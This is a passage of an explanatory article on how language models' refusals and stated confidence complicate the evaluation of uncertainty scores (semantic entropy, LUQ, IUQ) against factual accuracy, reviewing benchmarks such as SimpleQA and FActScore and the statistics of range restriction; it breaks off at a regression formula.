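# Evaluating uncertainty scores for language models that refuse questions or state their own confidence

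## Uncertainty scores, stated confidence, refusals and factual accuracy

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent but false answers. Research on uncertainty estimation tries to score how likely each answer is to be wrong. A high score can be a reason to withhold the answer, check it against outside sources, send the question to a stronger model or hand it to a human expert (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). Researchers usually test these scores against factual accuracy, by checking whether answers with high uncertainty are wrong more often than the rest.

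The test assumes that there is an answer to check. Many current models decline to answer when their confidence is low, or state their confidence, which makes the result much harder to interpret. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The right answer is Wout Weghorst. One model guesses "Virgil van Dijk", while another replies "I don't know the answer to that question".

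Suppose a researcher asks each model the question ten more times and uses disagreement among the replies as the uncertainty score. The guessing model might name van Dijk five times, Weghorst three times and Memphis Depay twice. Its replies disagree and its answer is wrong, which adds to the evidence that disagreement goes with error. The refusing model gives ten versions of "I don't know". These all agree, so its score, taken at face value, is the lowest possible, and there is no answer to mark right or wrong. The researcher can drop the question or assign it values by rule. Dropping it removes the kind of question on which the score could have been useful.

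Real models differ this much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini left 1 unanswered, got 24 right and got 75 wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52 unanswered, got 22 right and got 26 wrong. A researcher testing an uncertainty score would therefore have 99 answers from o4-mini but only 48 from gpt-5-thinking-mini. Most of gpt-5-thinking-mini's refusals probably took the place of errors, since the two models got nearly the same number right, but these figures can't show how it would have done on the 52 questions it refused. The older figures from Wei and colleagues include an even wider gap, with GPT-4o-mini leaving 0.9% of the questions unattempted and Claude-3-haiku leaving 75.3%.

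Models also refuse for reasons other than ignorance. *Know Your Limits*, by Wen, Yao and colleagues, separates questions that nobody could answer, questions beyond the model's own knowledge, and questions it should decline on ethical grounds. The difficulty described here comes from refusals of the second kind of question, such as those gpt-5-thinking-mini gives on SimpleQA, where the questions have answers that the model doesn't know.

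### Scores from token probabilities and repeated samples

An external uncertainty score is a number that researchers compute from a model's token probabilities or from repeated samples, ignoring any remark about certainty in the answer itself. The cheapest version uses the probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the question x and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get tiny products simply for being long, so researchers usually take logarithms and average them over the n tokens. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, turn the average into a score between 0 and 1:

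u = 1 − exp[ (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) ]

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71, so the uncertainty is 0.29. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this averaging has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. A worse problem is that a model can be sure of a fact and still split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which raises the uncertainty score even though the answers mean the same thing.

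Sampling consistency is the agreement among several answers from the same model to the same question, and measuring it requires only the text of the answers. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times, grouped identical strings and took the frequency of the most common answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, describe a more general method, which is to sample m answers, compute a similarity for every pair and combine the similarities into one number. The similarity can be word overlap, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of words in either. Word overlap is fast to compute but can miss a negation such as "not". Alternatively, a small classifier can judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another, which lets a researcher count distinct meanings. Asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, a model might answer "Olympia",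 "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth", which are three strings with two distinct meanings. Paragraph-length answers need a more elaborate method, such as LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification).

Semantic entropy refines the count by weighing each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers and put two in the same group when each implies the other in the context of the question. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy:

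SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

If a company doesn't release token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can be used to estimate P(c | x). In their experiments, this discrete version did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. The guessing model's ten answers split five, three and two, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the entropy is about 1.03. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

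The grouping can wrongly separate answers that differ only in detail. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998"; the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Better grouping would not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every sample, because semantic entropy only catches errors that vary between samples.

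Ten refusals also form one group. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions afresh, but it often declined to answer. So if more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set its uncertainty to the maximum. This rule is sensible, but it means that part of the score reflects refusals. If the score then predicts errors, it does so partly because GPT-4 declined to answer.

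### Uncertainty about a question and confidence in one answer

Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which much of the literature does not clearly separate. Uncertainty about a question, U(x), depends only on the question x and describes how widely the model's possible answers vary. Confidence in one answer, C(x, s), also depends on the answer s. In the World Cup example, U(x) is the semantic entropy of 1.03, whichever name the model gives, while C(x, s) is 0.5 for van Dijk and 0.2 for Depay. When Lin and colleagues used both measures to predict whether a given response was correct, confidence was more reliable.

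Variation among a model's answers doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong, either. Their example is the year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a well-informed model could give either year and have a defensible answer.

The distinction between uncertainty about a question, U(x), and confidence in a specific answer, C(x, s), matters more when a model refuses. A refused question still has a U(x) in principle, because the model could have given a range of answers, but it has no C(x, s) because there is no answer s. Average token log-probability scores the text the model produced, so on a refused question it measures how fluently the model wrote its refusal. Tao and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison of 80 models partly because it describes a question rather than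 a specific output.

### Stated confidence

The most direct way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a percentage chance that it was correct. Asking for a guess discourages refusals, which changes the behaviour under study. Accuracy rose with the stated percentage, but the models were consistently overconfident. Other prompts ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which makes it harder for the model to assign all the probability to one answer.

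Linguistic stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses through its wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a series of assertions, each more or less decisive. For example, a model might state without qualification that Barack Obama is an American politician, but hedge his birth year with "I think" and "I'm not sure". The response is faithful if the decisiveness of every assertion matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. To turn such phrases into a number, researchers have another language model, the judge, rate how much doubt they convey.

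Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often failed to follow the requested format or left out any cue about certainty. Their judge tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The hedging score therefore seemed good at detecting the small models' errors when it was largely detecting failures to follow instructions. Wang and Zhang worry more broadly that both numerical confidence and hedges may reflect a style of communication the model has learned rather than its knowledge.

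There is no clear boundary between a heavily hedged answer and a refusal. Wen and colleagues define refusal as a value between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full refusal, and count a reply that declines to answer but then offers a tentative answer as a partial refusal. Most evaluations require a yes-or-no label, so evaluators have to decide whether such a reply counts as a refusal.

### Grading the answers

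For long answers a common measure is FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every one against a reference source. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, keeps these two steps. The factuality score of a response y is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

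Min and colleagues asked models for biographies and scored each one by the percentage of its facts that Wikipedia supports, so that a partly supported biography gets partial credit. They show one biography with 66.7% of its facts supported and another with 10.0%; a rule that required every fact to be supported would give both zero. The score depends on whether Wikipedia backs each claim, which is a little different from whether the claim is true.

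A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Min and colleagues filtered out refusals before grading. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, answered 99.5% and scored 42.5%. If each refusal counts as a zero, the scores become 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead falls from about 16 points to about 8. Both comparisons are valid, but the first covers only the answers a reader receives, while the second covers every request, including those the model refuses.

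SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates refusals from wrong answers. A correct reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. If the reference answer is Weghorst, for example, a reply that names him but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect. A reply that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is graded "not attempted". One measure built from these grades is correct-given-attempted, the share of attempted answers that are correct.

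A language model grades the replies, and the boundary of "not attempted" is less clear than the definition suggests. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on only two. But *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, found recurring kinds of reply on which the automatic grading was unstable, including some where the dispute was over whether the model had attempted an answer. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts replies too vague to make a factual claim as "not attempted", along with admissions of ignorance. Any statistic that uses only attempted answers depends on these grading decisions.

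### Ranking and calibration

With an uncertainty u and an accuracy f for each answer, a researcher can ask how well they go together. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(fᵢ − f̄) / √[ Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² ]

Here ū and f̄ are the averages. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks. Suppose four biographies have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and factuality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The order is perfectly reversed, so Spearman correlation is −1. Pearson correlation is about −0.90, because the last point is not on the line through the other three. A good uncertainty score has a strongly negative correlation with factuality, though many papers flip the sign. Both coefficients depend on how much the answers in the sample vary, and removing the most uncertain answers can shrink them, an effect called range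 restriction.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.8, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tried, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They used versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which they report seldom refused, so the result shows how well the score works on models that guess rather than refuse.

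The risk-coverage curve shows how much an uncertainty score helps a user who is willing to discard answers. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers are kept, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If four of ten answers are wrong, risk is 40% at full coverage. If only one of the five least uncertain answers is wrong, risk is 20% at half coverage. A lower curve is better. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues prefer a similar curve that tracks average quality as uncertain outputs are removed. They point out that a rank correlation does not show how much a user gains, and that AUROC on long answers requires an arbitrary cut-off between good and bad.

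A model that refuses questions has already moved along this curve before anyone computes a score. In OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini has 48% coverage and a risk of 54%. If an external score ranked every right answer from its predecessor, o4-mini, above every wrong one, cutting o4-mini to the same coverage would leave 24 right and 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a risk of 50%. Discarding answers at random would leave its risk at 76%. The comparison isn't controlled because the models differ, but gpt-5-thinking-mini's refusals seem to achieve most of the risk reduction that an ideal score could have given o4-mini.

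Correlations, AUROC and risk-coverage curves are mainly about ranking, that is, whether the doubtful answers come out above the safe ones. Calibration is a separate matter: of the answers with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In this formula, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the error is 0.3. If it attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence in a well-calibrated set ruins the calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Tao and colleagues also found in practice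 that good calibration did not guarantee good ranking.

Researchers mostly test external scores on how well they rank answers, since a raw score such as an entropy of 1.03 is not a probability. Vashurin and colleagues convert raw scores into confidences by fitting a rising curve to answers of known quality, which preserves the scores' order. Percentages that a model states have to pass tests of both ranking and calibration, because people read them literally.

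An external score can also be used to decide when a system refuses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether their two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system declined to answer. This reduced both errors and correct answers. The remaining answers had already passed a consistency check, so a weak correlation between sampling consistency and accuracy among them would be little evidence that consistency is uninformative. A model trained to refuse may filter its answers in a similar way internally, with no rule that evaluators can inspect.

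A study of a model that refuses questions has to establish what a correlation measured only on attempted answers implies about the score, since refusals determine which answers are in the sample. It also has to establish how much the score improves error prediction for someone who already has the model's refusals and stated confidence.

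## Correlation studies of long answers

In *Luq*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an external uncertainty score on biographies written by six language models. The score tracked factual accuracy least well for GPT-4, the most accurate of the six and the only one that often refused. They concluded that such scores suit less accurate models that don't express doubt, and are more needed for them. The claim is plausible, but it combines low accuracy with a lack of expressed doubt, and results from six models do little to separate the effects of the two.

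### How LUQ works

Comparing whole replies suits short answers, which average 1.95 and 3.37 words in two common question sets, but the biographies averaged 206 to 307 words, depending on the model. Two biographies of the same person share so much text that they can score as similar overall even when they differ on important facts. In one of the paper's examples, a model consistently describes Ramesses IV as the third pharaoh of Egypt's 20th Dynasty but gives different dates for his reign.

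LUQ therefore works sentence by sentence. A researcher collects a first response to a prompt and n further samples. For each sentence s in one response, a small classifier reads another response r′ and produces a number for entailment, ℓₑ (r′ supports s), a number for contradiction, ℓ_c, and a number for neither. LUQ ignores the last of these and turns the other two into a probability of support:

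P(s, r′) = exp(ℓₑ) / [exp(ℓₑ) + exp(ℓ_c)]

Averaging over the k sentences of a response rᵢ gives the support it gets from r′, and averaging that over the n other responses gives the confidence in rᵢ:

S(rᵢ, r′) = (1/k) Σ P(sⱼ, r′)

C(x, rᵢ) = (1/n) Σ S(rᵢ, r′)

The uncertainty about the question x is the average shortfall in confidence over all n + 1 responses:

U(x) = [1/(n + 1)] Σ [1 − C(x, rᵢ)]

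Suppose a model writes three short responses about Ramesses IV, each with one sentence on his place in the dynasty and one on his reign. If the classifier gives the dynasty sentence a support of 0.95 in every comparison and the reign sentence 0.15, each response has a confidence of 0.55 and the uncertainty is 0.45.

If one biography mentions a prize that another leaves out, the second neither supports nor contradicts the first. Ignoring the "neither" outcome then makes the ratio depend on which of two weak signals happens to be larger.

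Zhang and colleagues also tried two variants. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with every single sentence of the other response and keeps the highest support score. This helps when the classifier performs poorly on long passages, but it requires many more comparisons. LUQ-Atomic first uses ChatGPT to break the response into atomic facts. Both variants correlated more strongly with factuality than LUQ did for all six models, and LUQ-Atomic did best. Zhang and colleagues warn that LUQ-Atomic may have an unfair advantage because FActScore, the study's measure of factuality, also used ChatGPT to split text into facts.

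### Results for six models

The prompts asked for short biographies of people from the FActScore dataset, which sorts 500 people into five bands, from "very rare" to "very frequent", based on their Wikipedia page views and how often they appear in training text. LUQ used all the responses to each prompt, but FActScore graded only the first, so the study compares uncertainty about a question with the accuracy of one answer to it.

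| Model | Factuality | Average uncertainty | Questions answered | Pearson correlation | Gain from rejecting 15% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 20.8% | 86.6% | −0.60 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 25.7% | 100% | −0.71 | 6.7 points |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 55.7% | 41.3% | 100% | −0.74 | 7.2 points |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | 55.8% | 100% | −0.78 | 6.1 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 61.7% | 98.9% | −0.85 | 6.3 points |
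| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | 55.3% | 100% | −0.72 | 5.0 points |

LUQ had the strongest Pearson correlation of the ten scores in the comparison for every model. On the three models that gave access to token probabilities, semantic entropy had correlations between −0.51 and −0.59, compared with −0.72 to −0.78 for LUQ. To check the grading, three annotators hand-graded 50 of the biographies Yi generated. LUQ's correlation with their grades was −0.69, close to the −0.73 it had with FActScore on the same task.

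GPT-4 answered every question about people in the three most familiar bands, but refused around 25% of those about "rare" people and 30% of those about "very rare" people. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 is better at detecting its own uncertainty. They also note that most of its answers cluster tightly at high factuality and low uncertainty. They don't see the weaker correlation for GPT-4 as evidence against LUQ, because less factual models that can't express uncertainty "are in greater need of external uncertainty measurements".

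The published correlations use the original factuality scores, so GPT-4's −0.60 covers only the questions it attempted. Zhang and colleagues also defined penalised scores, which give each refused question a factuality of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, but used them only for averages. Correlations computed from penalised scores would have paired the lowest factuality with the highest uncertainty for every refusal, as a perfect uncertainty score would for the worst answers. This would have made GPT-4's correlation look stronger even if LUQ was uninformative on those questions.

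The penalised averages also show that the table's response rate of 86.6% for GPT-4 is probably wrong. At that rate, counting refusals as 0% factual and 100% uncertain should lower average factuality from 80.8% to 70.0% and raise average uncertainty from 20.8% to 31.4%. The paper gives 72.4% and 29.0%. Both match a response rate of 89.6%, which differs from the printed rate by one digit. The refusals by band also support the higher rate. If the five bands are about equal in size, refusing a quarter of one and 30% of another means refusing 11% overall, which is closer to the 10.4% implied by the higher rate than to the 13.4% implied by the printed one.

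The number of people in the test is also uncertain. For a later experiment, the paper reports the share of final answers that came from each model, and each share matches a whole number out of 183. Gemini's response rate of 98.9% matches 181 out of 183 but no whole number out of 500. The main results therefore seem to cover 183 people, with GPT-4 refusing to answer for 19 of them.

### Whether accuracy or refusal explains GPT-4's result

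With samples of that size, the difference between GPT-4 and the next model, GPT-3.5, is uncertain. The standard formula for the error of a correlation gives overlapping 95% intervals, from about −0.50 to −0.69 for GPT-4 and from about −0.63 to −0.78 for GPT-3.5. The gap between Gemini (−0.85) and Vicuna (−0.72) is much harder to attribute to chance, yet those two models have nearly the same factuality and almost never refuse. Evidently, something other than accuracy and refusal can change the correlation by more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

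If accuracy alone weakened the correlation, the effect should also appear among the five models that seldom or never refuse. Gemini belongs in this group because its few refusals mostly concerned sensitive content and regulatory limits. From GPT-3.5 through Yi and Tulu to Gemini, factuality falls and the correlation gets stronger, as the claim predicts. But the correlation for Vicuna, the least factual model, is almost as weak as for GPT-3.5, the most factual of the five. The rank correlation between factuality and the strength of LUQ's correlation is −0.4, and about a quarter of random orderings of five models would give a negative correlation at least that strong. The five models therefore show no clear trend, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one.

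GPT-4 doesn't consistently have the weakest correlation with the study's other scores either. With lexical similarity, which compares the wording of whole responses, the correlation was −0.45 for GPT-4 and −0.38 for Vicuna. With a score that estimates how many distinct meanings the responses contain, it was −0.37 for GPT-4 and −0.30 for GPT-3.5. These scores are weaker than LUQ, so their ordering of models deserves less trust, but if external scores generally worked less well on more accurate models, some sign of that should appear in these results too.

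GPT-4 is the only model in the study that combines high accuracy with many refusals prompted by doubt. Its result could come from its accuracy, since a model that gets most things right leaves little variation for a score to predict. It could also come from its refusals, if GPT-4 declined to answer about the people on whom it would have been both uncertain and wrong. Or GPT-4's samples may be more alike than those of other models. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, the correlations for GPT-3.5, Yi and Vicuna weakened, probably because there is less disagreement to detect among more uniform answers. They ran all six models at a temperature of 0.7 in the main test, but the same temperature may not produce the same variety in every model. Testing a more accurate model that answers every question, or an inaccurate one that refuses many,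 would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Selective answering and the models' need for a score

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that used LUQ to make the other five models refuse. Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's questions by uncertainty and dropped the answers to the most uncertain 15%, roughly the share they thought GPT-4 refused. This raised each model's average factuality by 5.0 to 7.2 points. Vicuna, the least factual model, gained the least, which at first sight contradicts the idea that less factual models benefit most.

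This is partly because a model's maximum gain depends on its starting average. Dropping 15% of answers raises the average by at most 0.15/0.85 of its starting value, which happens when all the dropped answers have a factuality of zero. Vicuna could therefore have gained at most 7.5 points, and GPT-3.5 at most 12.1. GPT-3.5 achieved 56% of its maximum gain, Vicuna 67%, Yi and Tulu 73% each, and Gemini 83%. The correlations put the models in the same order, so the experiment confirms that LUQ works best at ranking Gemini's answers but adds no independent support for a link with accuracy.

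The averages also imply that about 30% of the facts in GPT-3.5's dropped biographies were correct, compared with about 8% for Gemini. Filtering with LUQ would therefore discard a fair amount of true information from GPT-3.5 but very little from Gemini.

Vicuna has more errors for the score to catch than GPT-3.5, but a modest filter helped it less and left most of its facts unsupported. After the filter removed 15% of Vicuna's answers, the share of unsupported facts fell from 57.5% to 52.5%, a reduction of about a tenth. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 31.7% to 25.0%, or by about a fifth.

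The need for an uncertainty score can also mean the value it adds beyond the model's own refusals and stated confidence, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure. If a model never refuses, its refusals give users no warning, so any useful score adds something, whatever the model's accuracy. For GPT-4, the test would compare a user who sees only its refusals with one who also sees LUQ. The correlation of −0.60 among GPT-4's attempted answers, which Zhang and colleagues class as moderate, suggests that LUQ still had plenty to add.

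LUQ-Ensemble puts the same question to three models and keeps the response with the lowest uncertainty. Combining GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Yi gave a penalised factuality of 76.6%, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4 alone in the same experiment. GPT-4 supplied 60.1% of the final answers, so the method often chose another model's response even though GPT-4 had not refused to answer.

However, not all of that gain should be credited to LUQ. GPT-4's refusals count as zero in the penalised average and have maximum uncertainty by rule, so the ensemble replaces them with another model's answers. If about 43% of the facts in those answers were correct, replacing the refusals would explain the entire 4.5-point gain. The reported averages don't separate this effect from any improvement on the questions GPT-4 answered.

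The ensembles without GPT-4 avoid the problem because their members almost never refuse. Tulu, Gemini and Vicuna together reached 52.8%, compared with 47.2% for Tulu alone. Adding the much less factual Gemini and Vicuna to GPT-3.5 gained less than a tenth of a point, and 92% of the answers came from GPT-3.5. LUQ seems to help most in choosing between models of similar ability.

Later work has also used agreement among samples to decide when to refuse. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) describes consensus decoding, which builds one response from several samples and can decline to answer. The original biographies of the people it declined to write about had low FActScores on average. Alongside the FActScore, the paper reports how often each method responds and how many supported and unsupported facts it produces, so a reader can tell whether a higher average came from better answers or from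 answering less often.

### Comparisons on newer models

The six models in the LUQ study are old, and each comes from a different model family or generation. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it includes a larger and a smaller model from each of two families, GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also includes Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers used the 500 biography prompts and 400 new prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra samples for each prompt.

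The method they recommend, claim-response entailment, is close to LUQ-Atomic. It splits the first response into claims and averages the probability that each sampled response supports each claim. Unlike LUQ, it keeps the "neither" outcome, so a claim that a sample doesn't mention gets little support. This change improved detection of wrong claims for every model on both datasets. The table gives the share of correct claims and the Pearson correlation between the score and factuality. The correlations are positive because the score measures confidence.

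| Model | Correct claims, biographies | Correlation, biographies | Correct claims, science and geography | Correlation, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 0.56 | 74.1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7% | 0.68 | 68.0% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 0.69 | 68.5% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 0.73 | 70.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 0.70 | 73.4% | 0.09 |

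The results partly support the claim by Zhang and colleagues. The larger model has the lower correlation in both families and on both datasets. The GPT pair fits the claim well, since GPT-4o is also more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. The Gemini pair fits poorly because Pro is only one point more accurate than Flash on biographies and is less accurate on science and geography, where it still has the lower correlation. Across all five models the trend is weak. For example, GPT-4o-mini is the least accurate on biographies but has the second-lowest correlation there.

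The pattern also depends on the choice of score. Bouchard and colleagues tested an equivalent of the original LUQ, which gave 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, but 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.51 for Flash. Some scores that ask the model new questions about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did, reversed the order of the two GPT models. One of them, based on how rarely the answers contradict each other, gave 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini.

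All five LUQ-equivalent figures are lower than any that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024. The newer biographies were much shorter, at 80 to 96 words, and the study used a different classifier and grader, so the lower figures do not show that LUQ works less well on modern models.

Bouchard and colleagues don't discuss refusals. Their procedure extracts no claims from a passage without facts, so a refused biography would probably drop out of the results. Refusals might therefore contribute to GPT-4o's low correlation on biographies, where many of the subjects are obscure. They are a less likely cause on science and geography, because for each topic the researchers chose the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, and a model is unlikely to refuse to write about a well-known mountain or element. Yet the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is wider on those topics, where their correlations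 are 0.23 and 0.50 respectively.

Results for individual claims suggest why. On science and geography, the AUROC for telling correct claims from wrong ones was 0.70 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.67 for both Gemini models, so the large differences seen in the correlations almost disappear. A correlation across whole answers depends on some answers being much better than others, and when every subject is well documented, most answers may be about equally good. The score can then correlate weakly with the answers' averages even if it detects errors within an answer about as well as before. On biographies, the gaps within each pair of models were somewhat larger, at 0.72 against 0.77 for GPT and 0.76 against 0.79 for Gemini.

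The same data allow a rough check on whether weaker models would gain more from an external score. The researchers also asked each model how likely each of its claims was to be correct. On biographies, this stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini, and the external score's AUROC was about 0.11 higher for both. The external score's largest lead, about 0.17, was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second most accurate model. This comparison gives no sign that the lead is greater for less accurate models, but it doesn't measure how much the external score would add to stated confidence, since nobody combined the two.

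### A comparison that excludes refusals

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, explicitly removed refusals to keep the comparison between methods fair. LUQ, like semantic entropy, misses errors that a model repeats across samples, and IUQ addresses this. When they asked Llama 3.3 for five biographies of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, three supported the claim that he was an Irish architect. One biography made 11 claims, all wrong. When asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. IUQ uses such contradictions to lower the confidence assigned to a claim and to the claims that follow it.

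On biographies of 50 people, GPT-4o again had the weakest results. Simple agreement among five samples gave an AUROC of 0.73 for GPT-4o and between 0.82 and 0.90 for five open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral Small. IUQ raised all of these slightly, but GPT-4o's remained the lowest. By Fan and colleagues' own measure, GPT-4o also contradicted itself least when questioned about its claims. This suggests that GPT-4o invented less, although the measure is of consistency rather than accuracy.

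The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of how much excluding refusals could matter. Fifty people with five samples each should produce 250 biographies, but the count for GPT-4o is 235. The missing 15 are probably refusals, and the number is consistent with GPT-4o refusing all five times for three people. Suppose a fifth of GPT-4o's 4,759 claims were wrong, about the rate Bouchard and colleagues found, and each missing biography would have added 20 claims, all wrong and all scored as more uncertain than any correct claim. Including them would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to about 0.80. Even under these generous assumptions, GPT-4o's AUROC would stay below those of the other five models, so refusals could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it.

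The second dataset in the study covers better-known subjects, such as the International Monetary Fund and the Kepler space telescope, and all 250 of GPT-4o's responses remained. Its AUROC with IUQ was 0.73, in the middle of a range from 0.69 to 0.81, so GPT-4o was no longer at a disadvantage. Refusals may have caused the earlier disadvantage, since GPT-4o had none here, but the change of subject also narrowed other differences between the models. For example, the open models contradicted themselves far less than they had on biographies. With 50 subjects in each set, the comparison is too small to separate these explanations.

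### Weaker ranking without refusals

A model has one less reason to refuse when a task contains all the information it needs. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on generated tasks such as multiplying matrices. Each task has a single correct output, so a program can check every element without a language model as judge. When models reasoned before answering, whether because of a prompt or their training, their outputs were more accurate, but confidence scores were worse at ranking correct elements above wrong ones. The scores came mainly from token probabilities, so the result may not carry over to agreement among samples. It does show that an external score can become less informative as performance improves, even on tasks that don't require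 knowing obscure facts.

Amit and colleagues also distinguish between ranking claims well across a whole dataset and picking out the wrong claims within one answer. A score can do the first without the second by giving high confidence to easy questions and low confidence to hard ones. LUQ's correlations compare whole biographies, so they could partly reflect the difference between famous and obscure people. Zhang and colleagues found that the models were generally both more accurate and less uncertain about famous people. GPT-4 refused only questions about obscure people, which removed some of the easiest comparisons for a score that separates easy questions from hard ones.

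A model can leave doubtful claims out of an answer without refusing the question. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, had models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 judge the claims in their own long answers. Factuality tended to be lower where a model identified more of its unsupported claims as wrong. One possible explanation for this unexpected result is that a more factual model has already left out the claims it would reject, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it would judge correct. If so, those errors would also be harder to detect with an external score, even in a model that never refused a question.

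## Statistical theory of how refusals change a correlation

A university that wants to know whether its entrance test predicts good grades can check only the students it admitted, because the rejected applicants, most of whom scored low, have no grades. Removing part of a sample in this way usually weakens a correlation, even if the test works as well as ever. In an example from *Restricted Range*, a page from an online textbook, the correlation between grip strength and a second measurement is 0.63 among 147 workers but 0.47 among the 73 with the strongest grip. A model that refuses the questions it doubts also removes part of the sample, which can weaken the correlation measured for an uncertainty score.

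### Range restriction

Karl Pearson published the mathematics in 1903, in a paper on natural selection. Thorndike adapted it in 1949 into the corrections that psychologists still use, according to Hunter, Schmidt and Le, in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*. In the simplest case, factuality f falls along a straight line as uncertainty u rises, with some error e:

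f = a + bu + e

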